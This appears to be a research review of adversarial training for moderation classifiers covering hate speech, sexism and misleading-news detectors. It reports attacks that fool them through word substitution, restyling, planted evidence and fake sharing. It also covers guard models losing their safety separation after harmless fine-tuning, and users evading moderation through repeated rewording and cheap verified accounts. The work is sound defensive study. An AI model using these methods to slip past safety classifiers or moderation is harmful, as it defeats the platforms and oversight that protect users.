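*HALTT* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate speech classifiers got sharply worse on posts written long before or after their training data. Di Bonaventura and colleagues looked for the same effect in 20 newer models by calculating their F1 for each year on 3,000 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from an F1 of 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts.

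However, most of that fall probably happened because hateful posts became rarer. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, labelled every post harmless. The F1 on harmless posts for such a model is 2p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the share of posts that are harmless. Its score rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, so that share must have risen from about 50% to 71%. F1 on a class falls as the class becomes rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. GPT-4o's 2017 scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless ones. With those rates unchanged, its F1 on hateful posts would still have dropped to about 0.64 by 2022. Only the remaining 0.04 or so could reflect changes in how people write.

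Comparisons between models on the same posts don't have this problem. One by Di Bonaventura and colleagues is directly relevant to human-adversary training because it included four successive versions of the RoBERTa classifier that Vidgen and colleagues built over their rounds of hand-written attacks.

| Model | Average macro F1 on Reddit posts, 2017–2022 | Verdicts changed by a new word | Macro F1 on sentences in the new-word test |
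|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, version 1 | 0.60 | 3.5% | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, version 2 | 0.55 | 5.9% | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa, version 3 | 0.56 | 5.0% | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, version 4 | 0.59 | 6.5% | 0.57 |
| Perspective | 0.63 | 2.9% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 9.4% | 0.66 |

The new-word test used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, in which one sentence contained a word or sense that appeared between 2020 and 2023. A good model gives both sentences the same verdict. The differences are small, since 3.5% of the pairs is about 12 and 6.5% is about 22.

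More rounds of human-adversary training brought no gain on either test. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that the later versions are less robust than the first, but version 4 performs almost the same as version 1 on the Reddit posts, so it is safer to say only that the later versions are no better. The same rounds had greatly improved results on HateCheck, but most of that improvement seems to apply only to the kind of sentences annotators write.

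Standard test sets were generally a poor guide to performance over time. The 20 models' ranking on HateCheck had a correlation of −0.27 with their ranking on the Reddit posts. With so few models, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.59 to 0.13, so the true correlation may well be zero. It is unlikely to be strongly positive, as it would need to be for a platform to choose a classifier from a published ranking.

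### Training on edits that reverse the label

One way to stop a classifier from relying on accidental cues such as "kat" is to train it on counterfactually edited data, the general name for edited copies like those in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset. For example, "You are a fool" becomes "You are no fool". The two sentences differ by only one word, so the classifier has to use that word to tell them apart.

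Samory and colleagues asked crowd workers to edit sexist tweets until they were no longer sexist. Classifiers that had scored around 90% on ordinary test tweets fell below 70% when the edited tweets replaced the harmless ones. Adding edited tweets to the training data recovered much of the loss, and the strongest signs of a non-sexist tweet became general words such as "people" and "kid" instead of "kat".

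A harder test used 764 statements from psychological questionnaires on sexism, which are calm in tone and look nothing like tweets. Among classifiers trained on other material, the best scored 0.63 with edited examples in the training data and 0.60 without them. Even classifiers trained on the questionnaire statements reached only 0.72, so the statements are hard to classify.

*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) measured how training on edited posts affects performance on outside data, for both sexism and hate speech. The edited posts replaced part of the training data instead of adding to it, so the gain can't come from having more data. The scores are macro F1 for a BERT classifier.

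| Task | Test data | Without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Same source as training | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Sexism | Outside source | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | Same source as training | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Hate speech | Outside source | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training on edited data made both classifiers slightly worse on their original datasets and better on others, with a large gain for sexism and a small one for hate speech. The loss would be expected if the classifiers stopped using cues that work only in one dataset.

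Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested the classifiers on tweets that mention gender from outside the training data. Training on edited examples reduced the share of sexist tweets that BERT missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless tweets it wrongly flagged from 16% to 37%. At those rates, if a forum had 1,000 posts that mention women, 50 of them sexist, the classifier trained on edited examples would catch about 33 of the 50 instead of 18, and wrongly flag about 350 harmless posts instead of 150.

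The false positives probably come from the way people edit. In 79% of the sexism edits, the annotator changed a word for gender, since replacing "women" is the quickest way to make a sexist sentence harmless. The word then appears mainly in the sexist half of each pair, so the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of sexism. Mixing in other kinds of edit, such as adding a negation, reduced the false positives on hate speech without lowering F1. Edits can even reduce false positives overall when they vary enough. On HateCheck, the BERT classifier trained on hate speech edits wrongly flagged 8% of harmless posts, down from 24%. More than half of those edits changed words that express feeling, and the classifier learned to accept friendly statements about minorities.

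Writing edits by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with those of ChatGPT and two smaller models, testing on several outside datasets. Human edits worked best for hate speech, followed by ChatGPT's, and a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best for sexism. Many automatic edits failed to change the label. In samples of 100, ChatGPT's edits left the text sexist in 14 cases and failed to reverse the hate speech label in 42. The smaller models changed too little, while ChatGPT tended to rewrite the whole sentence. In hate speech posts, ChatGPT changed an average of 14.5 words, compared with 6.7 for people.

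Results since then are mixed. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, to edit the tweets in Samory and colleagues' dataset. They trained the classifier to keep each tweet's internal representation close to that of a copy with irrelevant words blanked out, and far from that of the edited copy with the opposite label. The table gives accuracy in percent for RoBERTa-large, a bigger classifier than those in the earlier tests.

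| Training | Ordinary tweets | Edited tweets | Outside statements about the workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92.7 | 49.2 | 81.0 |
| Human edits | 91.8 | 91.8 | 83.1 |
| SALAD | 93.1 | 88.5 | 83.4 |

Accuracy on edited tweets nearly doubled, but on outside statements it rose by only about two points. The large gain mainly shows that the classifier learned to handle edits. A stronger starting model may also have less to gain, since it already reached 81% on the outside data. In Dutch, *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports better classification after training on edits, though some of the gain may come from having more data. Edits from simple rules made the classifier treat groups more equally, despite often being ungrammatical, while the more fluent edits from a language model did not.

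None of this protects against disguise. In their 2021 experiment, Sen and colleagues also replaced words in the test posts with synonyms, and concluded that training on edits neither helped nor hurt. Their figures for hate speech look worse than that. On the altered posts, the F1 of the classifier trained on edits fell from 0.93 to 0.85, while that of the other classifier fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. The other classifier had an advantage, though, because the altered posts came from the source best represented in its training data.

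### Protection learned on irony

Omar and Mohaisen tested whether protection against disguises carries over to another dataset. They used three models, BERT, RoBERTa and the hate speech detector CNERG, and three sets of tweets, labelled for irony, hate and offensive language. Their attack finds the words that influence the classifier most and replaces them with words of similar meaning, using at most 1,000 queries per tweet. They then retrained all three models on altered irony tweets and attacked them again. All figures are accuracy in percent.

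| Test tweets | Model | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, after retraining on irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | BERT | 92.6 | 12.7 | 78.4 |
| Irony | RoBERTa | 87.4 | 14.9 | 70.1 |
| Irony | CNERG | 79.2 | 11.0 | 63.0 |
| Hate | BERT | 89.1 | 13.4 | 21.7 |
| Hate | RoBERTa | 87.0 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Hate | CNERG | 74.3 | 11.9 | 17.5 |
| Offensive | BERT | 90.6 | 8.0 | 16.7 |
| Offensive | RoBERTa | 88.0 | 6.8 | 12.9 |
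| Offensive | CNERG | 82.0 | 4.6 | 11.8 |

Retraining raised accuracy under attack by 52 to 66 points on irony, but by only 6 to 9 points on hate and offensive language, where accuracy stayed between 12% and 22%. Omar and Mohaisen attribute the difference to distribution shift. They take this as a sign that the robustness gained from adversarial training fades as a deployed model processes new data.

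The contrast is far too large to be chance. Each attack run used 200 altered examples, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 points for a single figure near 20% and about 7 for the difference between two such figures. A single gain of 6 points could be chance, but all six gains on hate and offensive language are positive, so there is probably some real transfer, though not much. One run of 200 examples would produce percentages in multiples of 0.5. The published percentages don't fit that pattern, so they may be averages over several runs, which would make them a little more precise.

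The cause of the contrast is less clear. A model trained to detect irony learns to give different answers from one trained to detect hate, since a friendly tweet can be ironic and a hateful one sincere. If retraining on irony made the models worse at judging hate even without an attack, that alone would lower their accuracy under attack, because tweets a model already misclassifies also count as errors there. The results don't include accuracy on unaltered hate tweets after the irony retraining, so this effect can't be separated from a loss of protection against attacks.

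The irony scores may also overstate the protection. Omar and Mohaisen describe splitting the altered examples into training and test sets. If the irony scores come from that test set, the models only had to recognise stored disguises from the same batch as their training examples. On Jigsaw comments, retrained classifiers did much better against stored disguises than against a new search for disguises. The transfer tests look more like a new search, so the gap between irony and hate may exist partly because the irony test was easier.

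Even so, it is plausible that training on word substitutions protects only narrowly. Training on altered irony tweets teaches the model substitutes for the words that matter for irony, but little about substitutes for insults, which are the words an attacker would change in a hateful tweet. Protection against misspellings might transfer better between subjects, because replacing a letter with a digit works the same way in any word, but the experiment included no misspellings.

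Results from classifying reviews as positive or negative give some support to the idea that narrow protection is common. Omar and Mohaisen cite their earlier work, in which an adversarially trained BERT was tested on reviews from a different source than its training data. Its accuracy was 15.8% on film reviews and 19.9% on Yelp reviews. These figures are as low as those for hate, although the task had not changed.

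The title of the paper speaks of making models "forget", which is a separate claim. A model forgets if it could resist an attack, then trains on something else, and afterwards can't resist the same attack. Omar and Mohaisen define a gap that is meant to capture this. With θ′ as the weights after ordinary retraining on new posts, the gap is

    (average loss of θ′ on new posts as written) − (average loss of θ′ on altered old posts)

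Their tables don't contain this quantity, because no experiment retrained the protected models on ordinary posts and then attacked the irony tweets again. The formula is also an awkward measure of forgetting, since it compares two different sets of posts. Comparing the loss on the same altered posts before and after the retraining would be more direct. The experiment used a change of dataset to represent the passage of time, and going from irony to hate is a bigger change than most forums go through in a year.

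### What later training can undo

There is still good reason to expect forgetting, because ordinary retraining minimises the loss on posts as written and does nothing to keep the weights at values that classify altered posts correctly. The toy classifier with two weights, one for insulting and one for friendly wording, shows how quickly a model can lose its protection. After the adversarial step, it caught the shifted insult but wrongly flagged a friendly, harmless post at (0.2, 0.6), with a probability of about 0.525.

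Suppose the forum now retrains on that harmless post with its correct label. With the same step size of 2, each weight changes by −2 × 0.525 × the matching number in the post, so the first weight falls by about 0.21 and the second by about 0.63.

| Weights | Insult, as written | Insult, after the worst shift | Friendly harmless post |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), before adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
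| (2.16, −0.55), after the adversarial step | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| (1.95, −1.18), after the ordinary step | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The ordinary training step corrects the false positive, and the classifier still catches the insult as written. It now makes no mistakes on undisguised posts, so a routine check would show an improvement. But adding pleasantries to a post lowers its score again, and the disguised insult gets through more easily than it did before any adversarial training. The single large step exaggerates the effect, but a real forum retrains on thousands of friendly posts, which could add up to a similar change. Including disguised insults in the data at every retraining would push the weights back, but it would also cause some false positives.

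Evidence from real models is indirect. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models that developers share on the website Hugging Face. Developers often fine-tune a shared model, or train it further for their own purpose, and others then fine-tune the result, forming a chain. The researchers collected 45,688 text classifiers, reconstructed which ones descended from which, and attacked 20 models and 10 chains with six methods. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by an average of 12.6% among models built on BERT, but it made models built on ELECTRA, which is pre-trained differently, harder to fool.

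In the same study, 71.3% of the altered texts that fooled a parent model also fooled the model descended from it. A platform that adapts a public classifier therefore inherits most of its weak points, and anyone can download the parent and look for them. But these were general public models that had not been selected for adversarial training. The study shows that later training raises or lowers robustness depending on the model, but not how long protection from adversarial training lasts.

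In the more recent *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found a more drastic loss in guard models, which are language models trained to screen text for safety. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data, with no attacker involved, can remove a guard model's ability to tell harmful text from harmless text, as they showed on Llama Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian. In each layer of the network, they identified the directions along which the internal representations of harmful and harmless text differ most, and followed them through fine-tuning. The separation between the two broke down, and the state of that separation predicted the model's behaviour better than how far the representations had moved.

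Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss for disturbing those directions. The penalty is larger for more important directions and grows when the new task conflicts with the safety task. A moderation team could in principle use a similar penalty to preserve what its classifier learned from altered examples. Hossain and colleagues measured the loss of basic detection rather than resistance to disguise, but a guard model that no longer recognises plain abuse is unlikely to recognise disguised abuse.

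A classifier can lose its abilities even if the platform never retrains it. Some systems feed the embeddings from a large language model into a small classifier that makes the final decision. If the platform updates the language model, the small classifier receives embeddings unlike those it was trained on. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates this by keeping a safety classifier fixed while shifting its input embeddings by increasing amounts. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.51, about the same as guessing, and most of the drop occurred within a narrow range of small shifts. At the largest shift, the classifier was right only 56% of the time when it reported 90% confidence. These shifts were artificial, so a real update might do less damage or more, but updating the language model without retesting the classifier would be reckless.

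Adversarial training can cause another kind of forgetting. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) points out that altered texts differ from the text a language model was first trained on, and that adversarial fine-tuning usually takes several times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning. Both move the weights further from their original values, so the model loses more of its general knowledge of language. A moderation classifier needs that knowledge to handle subjects missing from its own training data. Known countermeasures keep the weights near their original values or randomly restore some of them during training. Without these measures, a classifier trained heavily on disguised text may resist misspellings of familiar insults but handle new content less well.

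## Does it work for misleading posts?

People can usually recognise an insult from the text itself, but a false claim can look exactly like a true one. For example, someone might post "The Mill Road bridge is closed" on a neighbourhood forum. The same post is true on Monday, while engineers inspect the bridge, and false on Thursday, after it has reopened. A moderation classifier that reads only the post can't tell whether it is true, so it has to rely on signs that often accompany false claims.

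Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) write in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* that classifiers for misleading posts, often called fake news detectors, usually rely on writing style, the truth of the claims, and the context of social and traditional media. Adversarial training means something different for each of these.

| Detector | What it reads | What can change while the claim stays the same | What adversarial training adds |
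|---|---|---|---|
| Style-based | The text alone | Tone, vocabulary, the look of professional reporting | Rewritten copies with their original labels |
| Evidence-based | The text and documents on the same subject | The wording of the claim, or the documents | Harder false claims, together with the documents a search returns |
| Spread-based | Who shared the item, when, and how people replied | Shares, replies and accounts | Sharing records that include simulated fake activity |

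### Small edits

Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA, a benchmark that measures how easily software can change these detectors' verdicts. It covers heavily partisan news, propaganda in single sentences, claims supplied with evidence, and rumours in Twitter threads. They ran eight published attacks on four classifiers. One attack, which replaces words with others that a language model predicts are likely in the same place, changed the verdict on 90% of the news articles, 83% of the claims, 72% of the sentences and 62% of the rumour threads. It needed about 910 queries per article and 76 per sentence. Larger models were often more vulnerable, and attacks on Gemma, a large language model from 2024, succeeded up to 27% more often than attacks on BERT.

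BODEGA tests attacks but not defences, as did the CheckThat! 2024 robustness task that used it. According to *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), the organisers supplied three trained classifiers and the teams competed to fool them. The contest therefore shows how vulnerable ordinary classifiers are, but not how much adversarial training would help.

BODEGA's score favours small edits because it multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the verdict changed, how similar the two texts are in meaning, and how similar they are letter by letter. One attack that rephrased whole texts changed the verdict on 82% of the partisan articles but scored 0.00, because the results had almost nothing in common with the originals. A rewrite that kept every claim would also lose most of its score on the letter-by-letter comparison, so BODEGA is a poor guide to the danger from modern language models,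 which can reword a whole article.

An edit can also change the argument and still get a high similarity score. One of BODEGA's successful attacks replaced "Despite" with "Given" at the start of a sentence about the "hysteria of the left", and the classifier no longer detected propaganda. The edit turned the hysteria from an obstacle to the sentence's conclusion into a reason for it. *AtomEval* (2026) therefore proposes that tests of fact verification count only rewrites that preserve the original false claim. This check matters more for misleading posts than for abuse, because a small edit can make a claim true. On Thursday, for example, changing "The bridge is closed" to "The bridge was closed" makes the false claim true.

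### News in another style

Language models have made it easy to rewrite an entire text, and several teams have trained detectors to withstand this. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023), GPT-3.5 rewrote real test articles in the style of a tabloid and fake ones in the style of a mainstream outlet. All 13 existing detectors tested did worse on the rewritten articles, and the largest drop in F1 was 38 points.

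Wu and colleagues' defence, SheepDog, has GPT-3.5 write two more versions of each training article, one sober and one sensational. The training loss has three parts:

    error on the article
    + disagreement between the verdicts on the article and on its two rewrites
    + error in predicting why a fake article is fake

For the last part, a language model chooses reasons, such as a lack of credible sources, from a short list. The table compares SheepDog with an ordinarily trained RoBERTa, the model SheepDog starts from. PolitiFact contains political news, GossipCop contains celebrity news, and LUN contains reliable news alongside satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The scores are macro F1.

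| Detector | PolitiFact, as written | PolitiFact, restyled | GossipCop, as written | GossipCop, restyled | LUN, as written | LUN, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 71.0 | 82.1 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 | 81.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

SheepDog recovered much of the loss and did no worse on unaltered articles, whereas many of the abuse classifiers did worse on unaltered text after adversarial training. Nearly all of the gain came from the rewrites. The score on restyled LUN articles fell to 53.3 without them but was still 84.8 without the reasons.

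The test is harsher than a real attack in one respect. Besides making false stories look respectable, as someone spreading them might, it disguises true news as tabloid gossip, which no honest publisher does. The F1 scores therefore reflect both fake articles that the detector missed and real ones that it wrongly flagged. Those false positives aren't evasion, but they still matter because people often retell true news in an excited tone.

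The PolitiFact and GossipCop results measure performance on news later than the training articles, because the test set is the most recent fifth of the articles. The evidence on unfamiliar publishers is less clear. Wu and colleagues attribute the large gain on LUN to test articles from publishers absent from the training data, but they also describe a random split, which would normally put the same publishers in both the training and test sets.

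A fixed list of tones has a weakness, because a detector may learn those particular tones by heart. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, let a language model search for new ones. Their method, AdStyle, repeats four steps for ten rounds:

1. GPT-3.5 proposes 30 rewriting instructions after seeing how well earlier ones confused the detector.
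2. The software applies each instruction to 30 training articles and measures the detector's AUC on the results.
3. It keeps three instructions that bring the AUC close to 0.5, preserve the meaning and differ from one another.
4. It rewrites the training data with those three and trains the detector on the rewrites and the originals.

The target AUC is 0.5, the level of guessing, rather than the lowest possible value. A value far below 0.5 means the detector ranks real articles as more suspicious than fake ones, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the rewriting has damaged the content.

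The table gives the average AUC on articles rewritten in the styles of four publishers. GPT-3.5 rewrote the articles for the first three columns. For the last column, the attacker used Gemini-Pro, which was not involved in training.

| Training | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Posts about COVID-19 | PolitiFact, rewritten by Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.831 |
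| SheepDog | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 | 0.890 |
| AdStyle | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 | 0.912 |

On PolitiFact, AdStyle's advantage over ordinary training was 0.085 against GPT-3.5 and 0.081 against Gemini-Pro, so almost all of the protection carried over to the other rewriting model. However, both models imitated the same four publishers. Park and colleagues don't describe splitting the data by date, so their results don't show whether the gain lasts on later news. The COVID-19 posts come from social media, so they are the closest of these tests to what a forum moderates.

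### Tone, framing and the worst rewrite

A classifier trained to withstand changes in publisher style can still fail when the emotional tone changes. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to rewrite every test article in a neutral tone. SheepDog's F1 fell from 89.9 to 83.0 on PolitiFact and from 77.1 to 39.6 on GossipCop, where it flagged 96% of the fake articles and 93% of the real ones. Language models without special training made the opposite mistake of accepting too many articles as real. Llama 3.1 accepted 89% of the real PolitiFact articles in neutral form but caught only 36% of the fake ones.

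Tahmasebi and colleagues' remedy, AdSent, trains a Llama model on neutral versions of articles and neutralises each new article before classifying it. It scored 87.8 on the neutral PolitiFact articles and 78.3 on the neutral GossipCop ones. However, a platform using it would have to rewrite every post before classifying it.

*MANTIS* (2026) rewrites articles only during training. GPT-5-mini writes six versions of each article: mainstream or tabloid in style, neutral or emotional in tone, and framed as public information or as material to share. At each training step, the software picks the version with the highest loss, which reduces the worst-case search in the usual training objective to a comparison of six texts. The detector, a Llama model, then trains on that version and the original.

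The table shows what each component contributes on GossipCop. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified articles for which at least one of three rewrites changes the classification.

| Training | Macro F1, as written | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles only | 77.7 | 9.1% |
| Originals and a randomly chosen rewrite | 76.9 | 9.0% |
| Worst rewrite only | 75.2 | 8.7% |
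| Originals and the worst rewrite | 78.6 | 5.1% |

Adding random rewrites made almost no difference, while adding the hardest rewrite for each article cut successful attacks by nearly half. On PolitiFact, *MANTIS* reports an attack success rate of 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for AdSent, but the test set has only 90 articles, so the difference is less than one article and too small to trust.

*MANTIS* also casts some doubt on SheepDog's collapse. Its GossipCop test made fake articles neutral and real ones more emotional, and SheepDog scored 76.2, about the same as on the originals. The two tests used different articles and altered them differently, so the collapse may depend on how a particular model writes neutral prose.

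The protection transferred only partly to styles outside the training data. The detector in *MANTIS* had an accuracy of 93.7% on the PolitiFact articles as written and at least 90.0% on the kinds of rewrite used in that paper. On Wu and colleagues' four sets of publisher styles, its accuracy was between 82.2% and 88.9%. Transfer to another language was much weaker. After training on English celebrity news, the detector classified Chinese news correctly 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and rewrites changed 19% of its correct classifications.

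### Does a detector that ignores style recognise the truth?

Training on many styles should push a detector to rely on content. If every article appears in sober and sensational versions with the same label, style no longer predicts the label, and the detector can reduce its loss only by using the content the versions share. The transfer results give this some support. AdSent beat SheepDog on all four publisher-style sets that Wu and colleagues had designed, even though it was trained on changes of tone rather than imitations of publishers.

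A post's content doesn't determine whether it is true. Training can teach a detector to give the same verdict on every version of "The Mill Road bridge is closed", but that claim can be true on Monday and false on Thursday. A detector that receives the same text on both days will then be wrong on one of them, however many styles it has trained on. It may also have learned a different shortcut, that stories about certain people or subjects were usually false in the training data.

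The GossipCop results are consistent with the reply. The detector in *MANTIS* was between 77.4% and 78.6% accurate on the original articles and all three kinds of rewrite, so disguising an article made almost no difference. It was still wrong on more than one article in five. On a forum where 50 of 1,000 news stories are false, a detector with that accuracy on both true and false stories would catch about 39 of the false ones and wrongly flag about 200 true ones.

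Using a larger model, which knows more facts, didn't solve the problem in this test either. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model from 2026, correctly judged 81% of the original PolitiFact articles and 60% of the GossipCop ones without special training or a search tool. Restyling cut its PolitiFact accuracy to between 62% and 66%.

Old datasets can also make a detector look better at judging new events than it is. PolitiFact and GossipCop belong to a collection published in 2020, so even the "later" articles in their test sets predate Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. The model may have learned during its general training how some of the stories turned out. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RADAR* by choosing news from after early 2021, around when the training data of their small detector, DeBERTa, ends.

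### Checking claims against evidence

Ma and colleagues' experiment changes an article's facts and keeps its style, which is the reverse of restyling. A language model alters a specific detail in a real article, such as a name, a number or a cause. In one example, the cause of an explosion is still unknown in the original, and the fake version attributes it to a badly sealed gas line. The detector then retrieves the three most similar passages from a collection of 811,000 news articles, which excludes the outlet that published the original, and judges the article alongside them.

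Training lasts five rounds. In each, the rewriting model produces 500 fakes, the detector trains on them along with 500 real articles, and the rewriting model receives written feedback on what gave its fakes away. The baseline is a detector trained once on the same number of fakes from a rewriting model that doesn't adapt. The table gives the AUC, averaged over three rewriting models.

| Detector | Benchmark's fake articles | Fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant, unseen in training |
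|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no evidence | 0.581 | 0.584 |
| Adversarial training, no evidence | 0.633 | 0.607 |
| Ordinary training, with evidence | 0.677 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training, with evidence | 0.750 | 0.694 |

Without evidence, even the adversarially trained detector did little better than guessing. When an article keeps its professional style and only a fact changes, the text contains few clues that it is misleading. Evidence alone helped more than adversarial training alone. Evidence also preserved more of the gain from adversarial training. Against GPT-5.3 Instant, that gain shrank from 0.052 to 0.023 without evidence, but only from 0.073 to 0.062 with it. Ma and colleagues used one dataset and didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

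The evidence helped only when the search found something relevant. When the retrieved passages shared little wording with the article, AUC was 0.609 with or without them. When the match was closer, the passages raised AUC by about 0.09 to 0.11. This is a serious limit for a forum, because a rumour about a local bridge may appear there before any newspaper covers it, and some rumours are never covered.

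An older contest, FEVER 2.0, tried the attack-and-repair cycle on systems that check claims against Wikipedia. *TMLab* (2019), an entry in the contest, describes three phases in which teams built systems, other teams wrote claims to break them, and a last group tried to repair the weaknesses. Systems had to label each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or lacking enough information there, and supply the sentences behind the label. According to Przybyła and colleagues, the three valid attacking entries relied on known difficulties such as arithmetic, the order of events, and facts that a system must combine from several places. Because these claims were new and harder rather than disguised versions of old ones, training on them would teach reasoning more than resistance to rewording.

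*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) sets out the contest's rule for discounting invalid attacks, which multiplies an attacker's score by the share of their claims that pass a check for grammar and correct labels. The contest also rated each system's resilience on all accepted claims together, which compares systems but doesn't isolate how much they gain from training on the attacks. There was little material for such training. *DeSePtion* (2020) lists 145,449 training claims in the original FEVER dataset, but only 1,174 development claims, 1,180 test claims and no training set in FEVER 2.0. Claims taken from popular Wikipedia pages are also a weak test of how well a system handles breaking news.

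Evidence-based detectors, unlike style-based ones, can be misled by false documents planted where they search. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed such attacks and the defences against them. They found methods for judging how reliable a document is and for tracing a wrong answer back to a planted one, but no defence aimed directly at attacks that manipulate which documents a search returns. Ma and colleagues' collection contained only published news, so their results don't cover planted evidence.

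### Judging a claim by how it spreads

A spread-based detector can classify a story without analyzing its claim closely. It learns, for example, which accounts tend to share false stories and how quickly those stories spread. An attacker therefore doesn't need to rewrite the story. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors by manipulating the activity around a news item in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*. In principle, developers could add simulated shares to their training records, keep the labels, and train the detector to classify each story the same way.

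Few researchers have tested anything like this. Wei and colleagues list adversarial training as a defence against rewritten text but not against manipulated spread. For altered sharing patterns, they name one defence, which treats each link between a user and a news item as possibly false. They found no defences against long campaigns by coordinated accounts or against false activity planted in the training data. There is therefore no good measure of whether robustness to fake sharing carries over to new topics or later events.

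Replies may offer some protection. In BODEGA, rumour threads were the hardest texts to attack. Przybyła and colleagues suggest this is because each post in a thread carries some hint about credibility, so an attacker has to change many of them. But on an anonymous board, one person can write both the rumour and the replies that agree with it. Without account histories, a detector that relies on how posts spread has little to use except the timing and wording of the replies.

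None of these experiments used posts from an anonymous platform. Wei and colleagues' list of about 30 representative misinformation datasets consists mainly of news, political claims, encyclopedia text, machine-written text and posts from Twitter, Weibo and Facebook. It also includes Fakeddit, from Reddit, which is only partly anonymous. Posts on anonymous boards are short and informal whether they are true or false, so a detector trained on news articles may find few of the style cues it learned. Restyling a post could then be pointless, but the detector would also have little basis for judging whether the post is misleading.

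## What can a determined user still do?

Most of the tests described so far disguise each harmful post once and check whether the classifier catches it. But if a forum blocks "You are a fool", the user can reword the insult and repost it until a version gets through. Researchers call this adaptive evasion, meaning repeated rewriting in response to the classifier's decisions. A single-attempt test understates the danger because the user needs only one success.

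### How retries add up

Suppose that each new variant of a post has a 6% chance of passing, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The chance that at least one of n variants passes is

    1 − (1 − 0.06)^n

which is 52% after 12 tries and about 90% after 38. A fixed test would correctly report that this classifier catches 94% of disguised posts, but a patient author would still beat it nine times out of ten. Better training delays this without preventing it. If the chance per try falls to 3%, the author needs 76 tries to reach 90%, and if it falls to 1%, about 230.

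Real tries aren't independent. Some posts are harder to disguise than others, and a classifier that has learned to read digits as letters will probably block the tenth digit swap as reliably as the first, so retries help less than the formula implies. But users also learn from each block which wording to avoid. The invented cases below all start at 6% but soon diverge.

| How the tries are related | After 1 try | After 12 tries | After 38 tries |
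|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant has an independent 6% chance | 6% | 52% | 90% |
| Half of the posts never pass, and each variant of the others has a 12% chance | 6% | 39% | 50% |
| The chance rises by one percentage point after each block | 6% | 77% | over 99% |

How quickly a user learns to evade moderation depends on what the platform reveals. Roblox replaces banned words with hash signs, which shows the user exactly which words to change. A forum that only refuses the post reveals less, but the user still learns that the post was blocked. Users can also learn from each other, so a variant that took one person 38 tries to find may work on the first try for someone who reads about it in the same thread.

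### What a new account costs

Yang and colleagues point out that repeated submissions can trigger rate limits, account restrictions or human review. Such limits apply to an account, so they are weak wherever a user can easily get another.

Many platforms check that a new user has a phone number by texting a code, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price of one verification over the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

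If a forum suspends an account after three blocked posts, an author who needs 38 tries will use 13 accounts. They cost about $3.40 at the American price and about $64 at the Japanese price. But when the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Most customers in this market are scammers and operators of automated accounts. Someone with a personal grudge may need only a new email address.

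4chan users have no accounts to replace. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the site's politics board, notes that bans there are tied to browser cookies or IP addresses. When moderators ban a range of addresses, they often block shared services that hide users' locations, which also blocks everyone else on those services.

People who return after a ban also behave differently from other offenders. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied 8,551 cases on Wikipedia in which a banned user opened another account and Wikipedia banned that one too. The original accounts had been active for a median of 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for banned users who didn't return. The returning users also swore less. The most persistent offenders may therefore be the hardest for a classifier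 to detect from their wording.

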